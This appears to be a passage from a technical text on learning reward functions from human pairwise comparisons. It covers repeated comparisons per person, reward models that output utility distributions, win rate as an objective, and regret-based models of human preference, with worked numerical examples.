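If one person judged the same pair many times, a Bradley–Terry fit to only that person's answers would recover their utility gap. Developers could then average the gaps across people. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats this takes.

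Let p be one person's probability of choosing y. One label per person reveals only the average of p across people. Two labels per person also reveal the average of p², and d labels per person reveal the averages of all powers up to p^d. The utility gap is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial in p, so no finite d determines its average exactly. But the remaining error shrinks exponentially as d grows, so d needs to grow only like log(1/Δ) to rank options whose average utilities differ by at least Δ.

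If a person picks y in W of d comparisons, one of their estimators puts the gap, in log-odds, at H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. With five answers from each student, the estimates average 0.93 for the 70 higher-income students and 2.28 for the 30 lower-income students. The totals are 65 for leaving the grant out and 68 for mentioning it, so the two options are now ranked correctly, though the minority's preferences still look far weaker than they are.

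Despite the logarithm, how much each extra repeat helps depends strongly on β. Each one cuts the smallest achievable error about fourfold when β = 1, but by only about 1% when β = 10. Repeats also aren't independent when people remember their first answer, and data with repeats are rarely available. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and that these were seldom repeats of the same comparison.

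### Reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that works with anonymous labels. Their reward model gives each response a distribution of utilities. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean m(y) and variance V(y), and training maximises the likelihood of the labels under

η = Φ((m(y) − m(y′)) / √(V(y) + V(y′))).

The impossibility still holds for a single pair. An η of 0.731 is consistent with two means 0.62 apart and a total variance of 1, but also with two means 6.2 apart and a total variance of 100. Comparisons among several responses can narrow the possibilities, but only by relying on the assumed shape of the distributions. The variance also doesn't separate noise within a person from disagreement between people.

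The method can still flag contested responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured the share of variation in utility that the response text explains. Although the model never received the raters' instructions, the share for the normal-distribution version fell from 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data to 0.53 on the two combined.

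They then scored each response cautiously, using a value near the bottom of its distribution instead of the mean. The test prompts were attempts to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of them, and the best cautious version did so for 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This protection is useful when raters followed conflicting instructions, but giving contested responses low scores could also penalize the Pell Grant information, which most students find mildly annoying.

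### The case for win rate as the goal

If the labels contain no intensities, one response is to stop trying to recover them. Zhang and Ranganath defend win rate, in the forms their theorem allows, because it requires only the comparison data. Average utility also requires assumptions, such as a noise model and a common scale for different people.

Win rate can also be defended on political grounds, because it gives each judgement one vote and nobody gains influence by claiming to care more. Any method that adds up reported intensities rewards exaggeration, whereas under average win rates a person who misreports can at most reverse some of their own votes.

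However, their theorem assumes that a higher η is better. For the students, this means that the answer with 55% support counts as better. The theorem shows which evaluations agree with pooled choices, but not whether a developer should follow those choices. Following them is often right for matters of taste, but they are a poor guide when the losing side would lose much more than the winning side would gain.

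The distortion results give some reason to optimise win rate even when the goal is high average utility. Nash learning, which optimises win rate, has the best worst-case guarantee among methods that use one comparison per user. A high win rate against the responses in the dataset carries a weaker guarantee.

### When people judge something else

We have assumed so far that each judge compares the quantity the model is meant to learn. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question this for reinforcement learning, where people often compare short clips of behaviour. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, but they propose that people instead judge *regret*, the amount by which the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones.

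Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and people compare two clips that both start five steps from the goal. In the first clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. In a deterministic environment, regret is the value of the starting position minus the sum of the clip's reward and the value of its final position. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If people judge by regret with logistic noise, they prefer the first clip 98.2% of the time.

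The logistic loss recovers that probability correctly and returns a margin of 4. A developer who uses the standard model will read this margin as a difference in reward, even though the two clips have equal rewards. Using a proper loss doesn't prevent this mistake, because the developer misunderstands what the choice is about.

Knox and colleagues collected human judgements in a grid-based driving task with no random outcomes. Regret predicted these judgements better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with the regret model tended to produce better policies. The paper also proves that unlimited comparisons generated by regret are enough to identify a reward function with the correct optimal policies. Comparisons generated by summed reward may not be enough, for example when the choices contain no noise.

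The two models agree when both clips start from the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. In a longer conversation, a judge may prefer a clarifying question because it leads to a better answer later, and a reward model that scores each reply separately would include that later benefit in the question's own score.
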